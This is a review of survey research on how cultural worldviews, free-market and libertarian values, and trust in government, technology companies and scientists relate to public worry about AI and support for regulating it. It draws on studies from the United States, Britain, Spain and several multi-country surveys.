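Yea-saying, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, is another possibility. Kahan's scales normally protect against it by mixing statements for and against each value, but the mixed version proved unreliable in small pilot surveys, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept only the statements in favour. A habitual agreer would score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and perhaps also on the questions about AI's benefits. There is a hint of this in the data, because the two values were less opposed among the public than among the students, and this difference between the groups shrank when the researchers removed inattentive respondents. Removing them barely changed most other results, but attention checks do not catch people who read carefully and still tend to agree.

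### A second test with all four types

Livingston's survey helps to separate these explanations because it used a different measure of worldview and did not control for techno-skepticism. The 834 American respondents, recruited through the same online supplier as in 2021, read a paragraph describing each way of life and rated from 0 to 10 how well it matched their own outlook. Livingston assigned each person to the type they rated highest and left out those with a tie. This method compares each person's ratings with one another, so a tendency to rate everything highly is less of a problem.

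Egalitarians were again the most favourable towards AI. Livingston measured aversion to AI with an index and controlled for age, sex, race, education, party, and knowledge and experience of AI. Fatalists scored 0.17 higher than egalitarians, and individualists and hierarchists each scored 0.13 higher, though the difference for hierarchists was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The index has a standard deviation of about 0.67, judging by the regression results, so these gaps are small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Livingston had predicted the opposite pattern for two of the groups, expecting egalitarians to be more averse than individualists and hierarchists.

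The four types did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw in AI. But that analysis included only about 300 people, because each respondent was randomly given questions about either risk or another subject, and a sample that small could easily have missed a modest difference. Livingston's evidence is therefore better on aversion to AI than on perceived risk.

Livingston also did not find the low concern among white men that Kahan considers the best evidence for his theory. White men were more averse to AI than Black men, and white women were the most averse of the four groups compared. Either AI does not threaten or support white men's status the way environmental rules do, or the theory explains less about AI than about older controversies.

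Two surveys from one supplier are limited evidence, but their agreement makes it less likely that the 2021 result came only from respondents' tendency to agree with statements or from the control for techno-skepticism. Nobody appears to have retested O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' full model since.

### What the 2021 model leaves open

The survey took place 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had strong opinions about AI and public support for it varied little between applications. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggests that worldviews matter more once people have information to interpret. If so, the 2021 figures may understate how much worldviews matter today, and the egalitarian result may have changed direction as people heard more about AI companies, job losses and biased systems.

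Cultural theorists also criticise Kahan's scales for leaving out part of the original theory, since they have no separate measures of hierarchy and fatalism. Kahan replies that fatalism looks more like a personality trait than a way of life, and that people with little group loyalty and a strong sense of rank are often far from passive. An example is the cowboy in cigarette advertisements, who resents government interference but expects to be obeyed on his own ranch. Livingston's results give the critics some support, because fatalists had the highest aversion.

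Kahan's scale includes statements in favour of hierarchy, but the 2021 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used only egalitarian ones. A person who rejects egalitarian statements may favour a strict social order or may just dislike redistribution. The distinction probably matters for attitudes towards AI that enforces order. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites research by Asbrock and colleagues on authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience that is close to hierarchy. Authoritarianism had a strong positive relationship with attitudes towards AI surveillance and only a small one with attitudes towards driverless cars. Similarly, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

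Their analysis also did not test combinations of values. In Kahan's theory, a hierarchical individualist's views can differ from what adding the two scores would predict, and the model had no term for this.

The hardest problem is establishing the direction of causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape opinions about AI, which is reasonable, because few people in 2021 would have changed their view of equality because of AI. They also assumed that seeing a benefit leads people to support AI, but people who already like AI may persuade themselves that it will benefit them. A model with that effect reversed can imply exactly the same correlations among the answers, in which case measures of fit cannot distinguish the two models. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the main argument for their model is theoretical.

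### Why a country's culture score is a poor substitute

Other studies use "culture" to mean differences between countries. They usually draw on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on several dimensions. One of these is uncertainty avoidance, the extent to which members of a culture feel threatened by unknown or ambiguous situations. Everyone in a country receives the same score, so the score can't help explain why two neighbours disagree about AI, which is the kind of difference cultural theory is meant to explain.

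The relationship between countries can even be the reverse of the relationship within them. Take two imaginary countries:

| | Individualists in population | Individualists worried | Others worried | Everyone worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 50% | 70% | 56% |
| Country B | 30% | 20% | 40% | 34% |

In both countries, individualists are 20 points less worried than their compatriots, but Country A, the more individualist of the two, is more worried overall. Something else, such as news coverage or unemployment, has raised worry throughout the population there. A researcher with only the national figures would conclude that individualism makes people worry.

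Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, applied Hofstede's country scores to 7,855 people surveyed in ten European countries in November 2019. Denmark had the lowest score for uncertainty avoidance (23) and Poland the highest (93). Respondents chose from a list of concerns about AI, including having nobody to complain to, unclear responsibility for accidents, and discrimination. Uncertainty avoidance scores had correlations of 0.02, 0.02 and −0.03 with these three concerns, so they explained less than 0.1% of the variance in each.

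After adding controls, Wilczek and colleagues found that people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance scores were more likely to choose the first two concerns. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the controls sorted the ten countries into five pairs with similar media systems. The effect of culture could then be estimated only from differences within each pair. Britain and Ireland have identical scores, and Denmark and Sweden are 6 points apart, so the estimate depends heavily on how Poland differs from the Czech Republic and France from Italy. With the same controls, uncertainty avoidance had no significant relationship with wanting government regulation.

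Comparing just two countries is even less likely to isolate the effect of culture. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares a German sample with a Chinese one and relates the differences to cultural values, but the two countries also differ in income, media and political system.

Political system may matter at least as much as culture. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used average answers from 47 countries, collected in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that people in less democratic countries accepted AI more. Adding a national index of individualism changed the result little. A country's democracy score alone accounted for 49% of the variance in acceptance among the 47 national averages. This figure is not comparable with an R² for individuals, because averaging removes disagreement between people in the same country. Kiss and Rosa-García warn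 against reading the relationship as cause and effect.

Testing worldviews outside the United States therefore means surveying individuals, and translating the American scales may not be enough. Kahan's team developed the scales' statements with American respondents, and he expects them to work poorly elsewhere. One statement is that criminals and "welfare cheats" get all the breaks, and he sees no reason to think that a Swede or a Brazilian would interpret it as an American does.

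## Free-market and libertarian values

Cultural theory predicts that individualists will play down AI's dangers, since accepting them would justify regulating business. By the same reasoning, people who believe in free markets might worry less about AI, oppose regulating it, or both. British evidence modestly supports the idea that they worry less. Most surveys find that they want rules for AI nearly as often as other people do, although a Spanish survey found a clear difference.

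### Free markets and two meanings of "libertarian"

Free-market belief is narrower than individualism. It concerns how far government should own firms, redistribute income and regulate business. Self-described libertarians usually combine it with a belief in personal freedom, so many would object both to a law on chatbots and to police cameras. The libertarian end of the British scale reflects only social values, so someone at that end could easily be a socialist.

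British researchers measure economic and social values separately because one poorly predicts the other. *The Measurement of Core Beliefs and Values* (2009), an article on how to build the two scales, reports that in British election surveys, people's views on nationalisation, redistribution and government intervention are consistently correlated with each other but largely unrelated to their views on moral questions.

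No published survey appears to compare self-described libertarians with other people on AI risk. Such a comparison is difficult partly because libertarians are few. In an American survey by PRRI, a research organisation, from the years of the Tea Party movement, 12% of Republicans were libertarians and 45% of libertarians were Republicans. If about a quarter of adults were Republicans, roughly 7% of adults were libertarians, or 70 people in a poll of 1,000. More than two-thirds of the libertarians were men, and men tend to worry less about AI than women do, so a study would also have to separate the effect of libertarian beliefs from that of sex.

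### Eight uses of AI in Britain

Much more is known about the two British scales. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used them in *BSA 42*, the 42nd British Social Attitudes report, to analyse a survey of about 3,000 members of a standing panel run by the research institute NatCen. NatCen recruits panel members from its main survey, for which it writes to a random sample of addresses (NatCen, 2025). This is therefore a probability sample, which is rare in research on AI and values.

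The survey covered eight uses of AI. For each one, respondents rated how beneficial they thought it was and how concerned they were about it, both on four-point scales. Sippy and colleagues then calculated a score for each person:

net benefit = benefit rating − concern rating

The score runs from −3 to 3. Someone who finds driverless cars "fairly" beneficial but is "very" concerned about them scores −1. The table compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

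| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
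| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The economic right in Britain scored higher than the left on everything except driverless cars. These differences remained statistically significant after Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education. They arose mostly because the right was somewhat less concerned about AI, not because it expected more benefit. For mental health chatbots, 36% of the left and 35% of the right saw a benefit, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned.

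Most of the gaps are small. Together, the two political scales and the five background traits explained 16% of the variance in opinions of facial recognition, 9% for welfare decisions, and between 1% and 5% for each of the other six uses.

Belief in markets also seems unlikely to explain the left-right gaps. If it did, the gaps should be widest for products that companies sell to consumers, and narrow or even reversed where AI gives the state more power. Instead, left and right differed by 0.8 points on welfare decisions and 0.7 on police facial recognition, but by only 0.1 on large language models and not at all on driverless cars. The third-widest gap was 0.5 points, for loan decisions. The three uses with the widest gaps all involve judging whether someone deserves money or suspicion. Sippy and colleagues suggest that people on the right might like AI in the welfare system because a machine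 would enforce the rules more reliably. That is a view about claimants, and people can favor small government without sharing it.

Facial recognition and driverless cars also show that the word "libertarian" can be misleading. Libertarians were much less favourable than authoritarians to facial recognition and less negative about driverless cars. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians see driverless cars as an innovation that widens choice and increases competition, but also that authoritarians may dislike the prospect of disorder on the roads. A high libertarian score is not evidence of enthusiasm for competition, and libertarians did not favour commercial uses in general. They scored lower than authoritarians on large language models and loan decisions, and their higher score for robotic care assistants disappeared once the analysis included the controls.

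### The reasons people gave

Respondents also chose from lists of possible benefits and concerns for each use. Economic values were closely related to worry about jobs, while social values were not. For robotic care assistants, 62% of the left and 44% of the right were concerned about job losses, compared with 52% of libertarians and 54% of authoritarians. Left and right had the same net score for driverless cars, but they still differed over jobs, which worried 60% of the left and 47% of the right.

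Concern about discrimination varied with both the left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales. For welfare decisions, 23% of people on the left were concerned about it, compared with 8% on the right. For police facial recognition, 25% of libertarians were concerned, compared with 9% of authoritarians.

There was only a little evidence that people who favour markets value efficiency more than others do. The right was more likely than the left to expect faster or more efficient decisions about welfare (55% against 49%) and loans (61% against 56%), but the left was more likely to expect such gains from driverless cars (35% against 30%). Libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to expect them for seven of the eight uses, all but police facial recognition.

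### Regulation in Britain

To gauge views on regulation, the survey asked what would make people "more comfortable" with the use of AI. Respondents could choose any number of eight measures, two of which involved government.

| Would make me more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that ban some uses and guide all others | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
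| Assurance that a government regulator finds the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

Overall, 72% chose laws, up from 62% in the previous survey. The 6-point gap between left and right is statistically significant after controls, but it accounts for only about half of one percent of the variance between the two groups. The gap between libertarians and authoritarians is slightly larger, with libertarians favoring laws more. That makes sense for people who worry about false accusations and discrimination, though it would be strange for opponents of government.

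Sippy and colleagues conclude that income and digital skills predict support for regulation better than politics does. People in households with more than £1,500 a month had 68% higher odds of choosing laws than people in poorer households, while each point to the right on the economic scale lowered the odds by about 11%. This comparison slightly understates how well politics predicts support, because the 11% is for a single point on a longer scale, while the 68% is for the whole difference between two income groups.

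The question itself is a more serious problem. Someone already at ease with AI may not need a law to feel more comfortable, and someone who wants nothing to do with AI may think no law could help. Neither would choose the regulation option, though the second person might vote for a ban. The question also didn't mention any downsides of regulation, such as higher prices or slower innovation, which a believer in free markets would be most likely to object to.

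### How worry and support for regulation come apart

People can like a technology and also want it regulated, because rules make it easier to trust something they intend to use. Airline passengers want safety inspections for the same reason. People who favour markets may also think that trade depends on law, since customers need a remedy when a product injures them.

Someone can also consistently distrust AI and oppose regulating it, because they expect officials to write bad rules or large companies to shape the rules so that smaller rivals cannot comply. Some people distrust government more than AI. Sippy and colleagues, summarising earlier American research, say that conservatives there tended to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight.

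The seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found a correlation of only 0.11 between perceived risk and support for regulation, partly because the relationship is not linear. After controls, people who saw AI mainly as a risk were the most likely to support regulation, but people who saw it mainly as an opportunity were more likely to support it than those who saw it as neither, who seem indifferent to both AI and rules about it.

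Even people who accept the main free-market argument against regulating AI often want it regulated. The University of Maryland's survey *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the proposals before Congress that it described. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports a Vanderbilt University poll in which 61% of Republicans, the party usually associated with free markets, favoured regulating AI, compared with 56% of Democrats. But party is a rough measure of economic belief, since many Republicans support tariffs and other limits on trade.

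### Surveys that measure economic beliefs directly

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* contains a better measure. Its 14,239 respondents, surveyed online in December 2025, answered three seven-point questions about economics:

- whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort
- whether ownership of business should be public or private
- whether governments should provide for everyone or people should provide for themselves

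The average of the three answers was effectively uncorrelated with support for regulating AI (0.02). After controls, the economic left scored only 0.13 points higher than the economic right on the seven-point question about regulation, and neither group differed significantly from the centre. The researchers had also predicted that the left would prefer rules written by governments to those written by technology companies, but that difference was modest too.

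People with right-wing economic views saw slightly more risk from AI, the opposite of the British result on worry. The correlation was 0.10, which explains 1% of the variance, and it is hard to interpret. The calculation pools countries as different as China and Germany, so it may partly reflect differences between countries rather than between people in the same country. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, which may have weakened the correlation. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that free-market believers are generally calmer about AI.

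The clearest evidence that market beliefs matter for regulation comes from Spain. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,269 adults online in April 2025. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they favoured regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.9, and about a third chose 10. Their ratings of three other policies (a state guarantee of a livelihood for everyone, climate laws even if they reduce growth, and rent control) were averaged into an index from 0, for the free market, to 10, for state intervention.

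Each point towards state intervention in the economy was associated with 0.16 points more support for AI regulation, after controlling for factors including trust in institutions and similarity to the EU's values. The predicted difference between the two ends of the index was 1.6 points, or about half a standard deviation. Left-right self-placement had no significant effect in the same model.

Miranda Olivares and colleagues call the index the strongest predictor in their model. That ranking is questionable, because they appear to compare coefficients for variables measured in different units. The result is also somewhat circular. Two of the three policies in the index restrict business, so the index partly measures a willingness to regulate anything. This may explain why market beliefs mattered in Spain but not in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where the economic questions did not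 mention regulation. The result suggests that people who favor regulation elsewhere also favor it for AI, but the Spanish survey does not show whether they worry about AI more.

The Spanish study also found that people who thought an authoritarian government could sometimes be preferable were less supportive of AI regulation. Sippy and colleagues likewise found authoritarians less supportive of AI laws than libertarians, although Miranda Olivares and colleagues present the Spanish result as contrary to the British findings.

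Market beliefs may also affect support for AI regulation indirectly, by shaping opinions about existing rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) examined this with a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend most directly on which others. Judgements about whether EU regulation was adequate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements, and most of ideology's influence passed through these judgements. Political views were more closely tied to regulatory attitudes among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. But the network can't establish that ideology came first.

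### An experiment with politicians' speeches

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how political arguments about AI change what people want from government. Their experiment involved 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and November 2024. Some read a short speech about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and lower wages and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no speech.

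In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. Respondents also wrote arguments for or against intervention, which a language model sorted into categories. The optimistic speech increased the use of pro-market arguments by 8.3 points, about three times the size of its effect on support for intervention. Evidently, many people adopted pro-market arguments without concluding that government should stay out.

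"Intervention" can mean helping the industry or restraining it, so Battiston and colleagues asked about nine specific policies. Some, such as tax credits and subsidies for innovation, would promote new technology. Others, such as a tax on robots, stronger regulation and the break-up of large technology companies, would restrain it or its makers. A third group, including unemployment benefits, a universal income and training, would compensate workers or prepare them for change. A strict believer in free markets would reject both the subsidies and the robot tax.

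The optimistic speech raised support for tax credits by 3.3 points, and its readers supported a robot tax less than readers of the pessimistic speech did. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on technology companies, for redistribution and for training, so enthusiasm for AI and support for a larger government role can grow together.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in the speeches' effects between people on the left and people on the right. Their "pro-market" category describes only what respondents wrote after the speeches, so they did not measure free-market belief as a value. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

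## Trust in government, technology companies and scientists

Trust could help predict both worry about AI and support for regulating it. People need some confidence in officials' ability to write and enforce a sensible law before they will support one, and some confidence in the companies that build AI to feel calm about it without a law. In one American survey, trust predicted support for slowing AI down far better than political orientation did. But the direction of the relationship depends on whom people trust and what the survey asks them to support.

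### Judging the people instead of the machine

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI model and decide whether it is safe. Rice and Wu (2025) argue in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* that people who can't judge a new technology use their trust in those who build it, regulate it or report on it as a shortcut. If those groups seem competent and well-meaning, people infer that the technology is probably acceptable.

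This reasoning implies that the effects of trust depend on the institution. Trust in technology companies should reduce worry and also support for regulation, because careful companies need less policing. Trust in government should reduce worry too, if people expect officials to step in before anything goes badly wrong. But it should increase support for regulation, because rules are only useful if the government can enforce them.

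Rice and Wu tested a simple version of the idea with a Pew phone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Respondents said whether AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society, and 65% of those who chose one said good. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how far they trusted their national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what was right for the country. People whose average trust rating was one point higher were about 10 percentage points more likely to call AI good, after controls for sex, age, education, religiousness and views of science.

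The relationship between trust and opinions of AI was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 economies, all but India, South Korea and Taiwan. It was weak, however, as trust accounted for only about 1.3% of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained. It also varied by institution. Trust in business leaders had the strongest relationship with opinions of AI, and trust in the military had none.

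If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, it should matter most among those who know least about AI. Rice and Wu did not report that comparison, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't show that people reason this way.

### Government, companies and support for a ban

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, kept trust in government apart from trust in companies. They used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults answered online between May and July of that year. The respondents came from commercial panels, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, race, education, income and region. Four averages served as predictors:

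- **Trust in government:** how far respondents trusted governments as a part of AI systems, plus two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI's development
- **Trust in companies:** how far they trusted companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control it
- **Trust in AI:** how far they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI
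- **Perceived risk:** whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm them, other Americans or future generations

One outcome, support for slowing AI down, combined three statements about public campaigns and government regulation for that purpose. The other, support for bans, combined three statements about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

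The table gives standardised coefficients from two versions of the analysis, one without perceived risk and one with it. Both control for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slow down | Ban | Slow down, with risk included | Ban, with risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
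| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

On their own, the controls explained only 8% of the variance in support for slowing down and 6% in support for bans. Political orientation had no significant relationship with support for slowing down. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans (0.11), but that difference was no longer significant once the model included perceived risk.

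The signs for government and companies match the predictions, but the positive coefficient for government is easy to misread. Taken alone, trust in government went with *less* support for slowing AI down. The correlation was −0.28 for the one question that asked directly about trust. People who trusted governments also tended to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI products (0.62), and both of those kinds of trust went with opposition to a slowdown. When Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the direct question, the coefficients were 0.09 for government, −0.21 for companies and −0.38 for AI. Together they roughly reproduce the correlation:

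0.09 + (0.68 × −0.21) + (0.62 × −0.38) ≈ −0.29

On average, Americans who trusted the government were less supportive of slowing AI down than those who did not. The coefficient is positive because, among people with the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of a slowdown.

The coefficient was also much smaller for the direct question (0.09) than for the three-question average (0.23). The other two questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so much of the original result reflects a belief that regulation can work. People can hold that belief without thinking the government is honest or well-intentioned. Bullock and colleagues warn that their measure may not apply to trust in government more broadly.

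Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which may have inflated the coefficients for perceived risk. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements means calling AI dangerous, and agreeing with any of the three ban statements means supporting a ban, so people with this tendency would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing down is worded the opposite way, which reduces this bias somewhat, and the coefficient for that outcome is smaller. But the difference is modest, and perceived risk would probably remain the strongest predictor even with better questions.

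### Whether to regulate and who should do it

Trust in government mattered much less in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-country survey of December 2025, but that survey measured different outcomes. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7 and, in an experiment, chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents were not asked whether governments should slow development or ban anything.

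On the first outcome, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People with high trust in their government scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that was not statistically significant and was about as small as the gap between the economic left and right. The gaps for age, education and income were about as large as the gap for perceived risk, at 0.60 points between the oldest and youngest groups, 0.66 between people with high and low education, and 0.62 between people with high and low income. All the predictors together, including country, explained 15% of the variance.

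People with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, but this difference was also not significant by the usual standard. A second analysis predicted only whether a person agreed that AI requires regulation. In that analysis, people with high trust had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a significant difference. Neither analysis shows the negative relationship found in the AIMS survey.

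The wording of the outcomes probably explains much of this. The average answer was 5.3 out of 7, and someone who admires AI companies can easily agree that AI needs *some* regulation. Someone who trusts those companies would find it much harder to support a ban on their most ambitious products. The two studies' results on government also differ less than they first seem to, because the AIMS coefficient for the direct trust question was small as well.

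In the experiment, each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in three ways:

- whether the aim was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

A computer combined the proposals' features at random. A safety aim raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, compared with only 3 points for having governments write the rules. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly.

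People with high trust in government preferred government rules more strongly than people with low trust. People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, but still favoured them slightly. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and made several of them, so the results are tentative, but they suggest that trust in an institution affects whether people want it to make the rules more than whether they want AI regulated at all.

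### Scientists and the people who build AI

Scientists are a third group whose judgement people might rely on. Eom and colleagues divided their American respondents into three levels on an index of what they call the cultural authority of science. The index covers trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

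| Share who | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as very or extremely risky for society | 53% | 44% | 48% |
| See AI as very or extremely beneficial for society | 18% | 22% | 37% |
| Support AI research | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Support federal funding for AI research | 32% | 45% | 62% |

People with high regard for science were much more likely than people with low regard to expect benefits from AI and to support research, but they saw almost as much risk. The result for benefits is partly circular, because anyone who thinks science and technology are good for society is likely to think the same of AI. The result for risk doesn't have this problem. It may be because scientists have publicised both the promise and the dangers of AI, which gives people who trust them reason to believe in both.

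Trust in AI scientists also differs from trust in scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked members of a national probability panel to rate AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists on 13 qualities. The table shows four of the average ratings, from 1 to 5, with higher ratings more favourable. The ratings of climate scientists come from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

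| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rated AI scientists almost as competent as other scientists but clearly less trustworthy. The lower trust matters for the shortcut explanation because competence doesn't reassure people who doubt an expert's motives. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI.

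Walter and colleagues did not say whether "AI scientists" meant university researchers or company employees. Many respondents may have thought of the companies, since these make the AI products people know. That would fit the high ratings for skill and low ratings for shared values, but the survey can't confirm it. The AIMS survey came closer to measuring views of company staff, with a question on whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. The average answer was 3.2, with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. That question covers executives as well as researchers, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a safety researcher at OpenAI more than its chief executive.

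Liberals and conservatives could hold similar opinions of AI for different reasons. Rice and Wu cite a 2020 American survey by Yang and colleagues in which liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did but trusted technology companies less. If both kinds of trust make people more favourable to AI, these differences would partly cancel out.

Political differences in views of AI scientists were small. Ideology explained 2% of the variance in overall ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Liberals rated all three groups higher. Ideology also did not predict support for federal funding of AI research, which depended most on whether people thought AI science was beneficial. In *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June 2025 summary of the study,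 Walter concluded that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

### Trust changes with the party in power

Trust in the government to regulate AI had become partisan by March 2025, two months after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. Pew asked 3,605 Americans that month how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it "a lot" or "some".

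Among the same people, the pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Democrats were therefore more willing to trust the EU as a regulator than their own country. Both parties largely distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey can be compared with results from 2024, when Biden was still president. The figures in its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* are for people with little or no confidence in each institution.

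| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans. Nationally, doubt rose only from 62% to 67% because the parties moved in opposite directions. The national figure for companies did not change because the parties' shifts cancelled out.

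These answers seem to reflect opinions of the current administration as much as any settled view of what governments can do. A Democrat may believe that federal agencies can regulate AI but expect the Trump administration not to try. Gottfried and colleagues asked about confidence in the government "to regulate AI effectively", so respondents could lack confidence because they doubted its ability or its willingness to do so.

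The AIMS result on trust in government may therefore depend on when the survey was done. In 2023 the people with most confidence in the government's regulation of AI were probably disproportionately Democrats, and by 2026 they were disproportionately Republicans. Bullock and colleagues controlled for political orientation, which partly addresses this. But if party affects what policy people expect from the government, the same questions could give a different coefficient under a different president.

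### Whether worry lowers trust

Most of these analyses treat trust as a possible cause of opinions about AI. But people may instead become worried about AI first and then lose trust in the companies that build it and the officials they think should have controlled it.

In the AIMS survey, people who saw more risk in AI had less trust in governments (−0.31), companies (−0.39) and AI products (−0.43). Trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans once perceived risk was controlled for, and Bullock and colleagues suggest that such trust matters mainly because it reduces the risk people see. But the result would be the same if worry made people both distrust companies and want bans. Distrust and support for bans would then be linked in the population as a whole, but not among people who are equally worried. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect.

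The reverse account is most convincing for trust in AI products, because saying "I trust chatbots" is close to giving an opinion about AI's risks. It is least convincing for general trust in institutions. Few people in early 2020 would have lost faith in their government, the press and business leaders because of AI, yet Rice and Wu found that trust in these institutions was still associated with more favourable opinions of AI. General trust also seems to extend to AI. Rice and Wu cite a survey by Gillespie and colleagues of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, which found that trust in institutions was strongly associated with confidence in those institutions to use and govern AI. A third factor could still explain both institutional trust and views of AI, such as a hopeful temperament or a hostility to elites that lowers trust in every institution.

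The party gap in trust in the government on AI almost certainly came from politics. Comparing the parties after the change of president provides a rough test. They were 18 points apart on trust in March 2025 but only 1 point apart on Pew's general question about concern that June. If worry about AI were the main reason for distrust, their trust should have been about equal too. Worry also can't easily explain why Democrats trusted the European Union so much more than the United States, since a person who thinks AI is too dangerous to control should doubt both.

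The same figures limit how much trust in government can explain about worry, because an 18-point gap in trust coincided with almost no gap in worry. Democrats did become more worried than Republicans by June 2026, which fits the idea that lower trust eventually produces more worry. But much else happened in those 15 months, and Pew's percentages don't show whether the Democrats who lost trust were the ones who became more worried.

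Evidence on how people respond to new information is also inconclusive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 study of government AI projects. General information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in the projects or their support for them, while existing trust in government and concern about privacy were stronger predictors. This counts slightly against the reverse account, because if worry about AI lowers trust, reassurance should have raised it. But the information may not have reassured anyone, in which case the study did not test whether worry affects trust.

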